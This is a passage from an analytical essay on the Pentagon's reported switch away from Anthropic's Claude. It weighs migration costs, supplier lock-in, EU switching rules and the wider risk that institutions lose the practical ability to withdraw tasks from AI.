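Evidence from March fits either account. Two people familiar with Maven told Reuters that many of its prompts and workflows had been built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and one said that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. On March 20 a Marine Corps colonel said that his service would not use Claude in Maven, according to Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs as part of Maven*. That decision does not show when the other services changed.

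Both accounts could be accurate if most users had moved by the summer while some installations or background functions still used Claude, or one account could be wrong. The difference matters for judging the speed of the exit because Maven was probably one of the hardest parts to move. The move took only a few months if it happened by early summer, but the whole period if it happened in late September.

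### What was quick and what was slow

| Part of the change | Time it took or was expected to take |
|---|---|
| Installing a different model | Minutes |
| Security approval for classified use | Months, or 12 to 18 months by Saunders's estimate |
| Rebuilding prompts, workflows and agents | Months for Maven, unknown elsewhere |
| Learning a new model's typical mistakes | Nobody measured it |

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that installing a new model was simple. Palantir had a reason to want customers to believe this, but the claim is plausible. A language model takes text and returns text, so the software around it needs only small changes to send requests to a different one.

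The department's procedures, rather than the technology, made approval slow. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes many months. A company without such rules would avoid most of this delay, though banks and hospitals have their own approval procedures.

The prompts and agents were slow to move because people had shaped them around one model. Anyone can copy a prompt, but an instruction that makes one model produce a neat table may make another leave out half the rows, so somebody has to test each one again. Developers at the Pentagon complained that they would lose agents they had made to sift through large amounts of data. AI can help rewrite prompts and agents, as it can with the custom code in accounting software, but a person still has to decide whether the new results are good enough.

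Retraining users may be the least visible part of switching models. Kahn expects people to keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement makes different ones. Suppose Claude gets 50 of every 1,000 summaries wrong, and experienced users catch 40 of those because they know where to look, so 10 errors get through. The new model gets only 40 wrong, but users catch just 12 because the errors are in unfamiliar places, so 28 get through. Until users learn where the new model tends to go wrong, they miss nearly three times as many errors, even though it is more accurate. An organisation that compared only the two error rates would expect an immediate improvement.

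This kind of knowledge belongs to the users and is tied to one supplier's product, so it is a switching cost in Klemperer's sense. The people who understood Claude best therefore had the most to lose by switching. According to the reports, leaving was difficult because of approval procedures, workflows and habits. None mentions records that only Anthropic could learn from. The case therefore tests two lock-in mechanisms, switching costs and users' learning, but not the advantage from data.

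### Whether the lead lasted

In March several users called Claude the best model available, and one contractor said Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. By September, according to Michael, people using Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster than either. If he was right, a lead that had seemed to make Claude hard to replace disappeared within about six months.

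The comparison is weak, though, because Michael was defending his own policy and users were probably comparing new versions of ChatGPT with older versions of Claude, which the department had been withdrawing since March. But the leading AI model does change often, and Michael said it could change every month. This may limit how long a supplier can keep customers through quality alone.

Another official's experience suggests that the features built around a model can matter more than the model. The official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could produce as much work as four hours on government systems, and attributed the difference to missing features. GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform for unclassified work, did not let the official build agents or use the AI inside an e-mail inbox. A department that had switched to a better model without those features would still have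 lost output.

### Several suppliers at once

Michael thought the Pentagon's mistake had been to rely on a single model, whichever company made it. The department now uses several. Lockheed Martin, a large defense contractor, already used several and said it expected "minimal impacts" from dropping Claude, since none of its work depended on a single supplier of language models. It said this in early March, before completing any change, and it had customers and shareholders to reassure.

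Running a second model costs money every year but saves money only if the first has to be replaced. Suppose that replacing the insurance office's claims software without preparation would cost $500,000, but only $100,000 if a second program already handled a tenth of the claims. If the second program costs $40,000 a year, it is worth having when the chance of a forced change is above 10 percent a year. Few offices would put the chance that high. But comparing the two programs would also show whether the first is still more accurate.

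Market shares are a poor guide to how many organisations have prepared in this way. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 percent of companies' use of language models through programming interfaces. The estimate comes from a 2025 publication by Tully and colleagues at Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic and so gains if customers see Anthropic as a market leader. The total would be the same whether every company divided its work among all three suppliers or each used only one. Most companies that used all three could drop one within days, but those that used only one would face something like the Pentagon's problem.

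Figures on new users have a similar weakness. Anthropic said that more than a million people a day signed up for Claude in the first week of March, when the dispute was in the news, and that Claude became the top AI app in Apple's store in more than 20 countries. These are the company's own numbers, and they don't measure how many of those people stopped using ChatGPT or Gemini, as a person can easily keep all three.

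Having several suppliers protects one organisation better than it protects a whole economy. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* points out that a failure at one of three dominant suppliers could affect many companies at once. If they all switched to the other two on the same day, those two might not have enough computing capacity.

### European rules on switching

The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, is meant to make it easier to switch cloud services, through which many companies get access to AI models. As adopted in 2023, it lets customers leave with no more than two months' notice and normally gives the old provider 30 days to complete the transfer. It also requires providers to let customers export their data, and it bans switching charges from January 12, 2027.

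It is less clear how far these rules cover access to an AI model, as opposed to the storage and computing around it. Either way, they would have helped little with the slow parts of the Pentagon's exit. The law deals with obstacles that a supplier creates, and Anthropic was not withholding the department's data or charging it to leave. Most of the obstacles were on the customer's side, because a customer with a full export of its prompts still has to test them on another model, get the new system approved and retrain its staff.

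### Keeping the right to withdraw but not the means

The Pentagon replaced one AI model with others. Several writers worry about a deeper dependence, in which an institution is legally free to take a task back from AI but can no longer do so in practice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes an organisation that still has the authority and physical access to switch a system off but no workable alternative to it.

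When people delegate decisions to AI, they can lose the skill to make those decisions themselves, which leads them to delegate more. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) argues that in public administration, this loss of expertise can make automated decisions hard to reverse even when the system performs badly or the public wants something else. Work around an automated system also speeds up to match it, as happened in share trading. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) concludes that removing AI from the armed forces would endanger a country's security, so governments would in effect have to keep it.

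Changing AI suppliers can be much less disruptive than giving up AI. In a hypothetical intelligence unit, 100 analysts use AI to produce three times as many reports as they could alone. If changing the supplier lowers their output by 20 percent for seven months, the unit loses about 12 percent of one year's work. If it gives up AI, output falls by two-thirds and stays there unless the unit hires 200 more analysts. The unit's commander has the authority to order either change but would probably order only the first.

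Managers can also lose some authority to a system without ever considering leaving it. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) uses the economists Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information. If a system picks the three options a manager sees, it has some real authority even though the manager signs the decision. If it leaves out a better option, the manager may never see a reason to withdraw the task.

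Sienicki and Sienicki do not think this outcome is inevitable. They expect independent backups, people who keep the expertise, and rehearsed transitions to make withdrawal easier. The disagreement is mainly about whether institutions will pay for these things while the system is working well. The closure of Loran-C is a reason to doubt that they will, although the aviation authorities' decision to keep radio beacons gives some confidence.

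### The critic's reply

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises two scenarios in which people gradually lose influence to AI. In both, every feedback loop makes matters worse, and society slides towards disaster with hardly any opposition. Jedlička thinks this unlikely, because people notice what is happening to them, organise and fight back. Jedlička's examples include the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the American screenwriters who demanded rules on the use of AI in 2023. Jedlička borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, in which new technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

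History only partly supports this reply. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The paper also lists path dependence and lock-in among the forces that will shape AI's future, so it disputes that the loss of control would be smooth and unopposed, but not that past choices can become hard to reverse. People also can't resist a dependence they don't know about, and the accountants who lost the ability to track fixed assets found out after their firm had dropped the program.

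*Artificial Intelligence in Government* hypothesizes that the public will support government AI less if people believe that dependence on it can't be undone. This would help Jedlička's side, because if the belief arose early enough, the loss of support would slow adoption before the dependence became complete.

### How far the Pentagon case bears on the argument

The military's exit from Claude fits Jedlička's account in one respect. A conflict between people, unrelated to how well the model worked, took about seven months to reverse a deployment that its users liked, while the country was at war with Iran. Someone who looked only at how widely the military used Claude and how reluctant its staff were to give it up would probably have predicted that it would stay.

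But the conflict was over who would set the terms for the military's use of AI, and neither side proposed that the military do without it. The department could order the change because other models were only slightly behind. The same order would have been a much harder test of the argument if Claude had been several years ahead of its rivals, or if Anthropic had been the only supplier.

Staff in a few places went back to doing some tasks by hand. In March, one official said they were using tools like Microsoft Excel for work they had previously given to Claude, such as searching large datasets. They could do this partly because they had not depended on Claude for long. It had been available on classified networks for at most about 16 months when the order came, whereas the accountants had relied on their program for seven years. The report does not describe the speed or quality of the manual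 work.

The Pentagon's overall reliance on AI seems to have grown during the exit. Another official told Vincent that staff must run their work through AI at least once before bringing it to the official's office. The rule was meant to make people learn a new skill, but after several years, a unit might have nobody who had recently produced a report without AI. The Pentagon was possibly becoming more locked in to automation, even as its lock-in to any one supplier decreased.

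*Who Can Change Course?* (2026) uses the term "retained option value" for an institution's practical room to change course after committing its resources. It also lists what an institution needs to act on a well-founded complaint: a way to record the evidence, access to someone responsible, a reasoned answer, and the power to change the contract or the deployment. The Pentagon clearly had that power. The case is much less informative about the other three, because the order did not begin with evidence that Claude had become worse.
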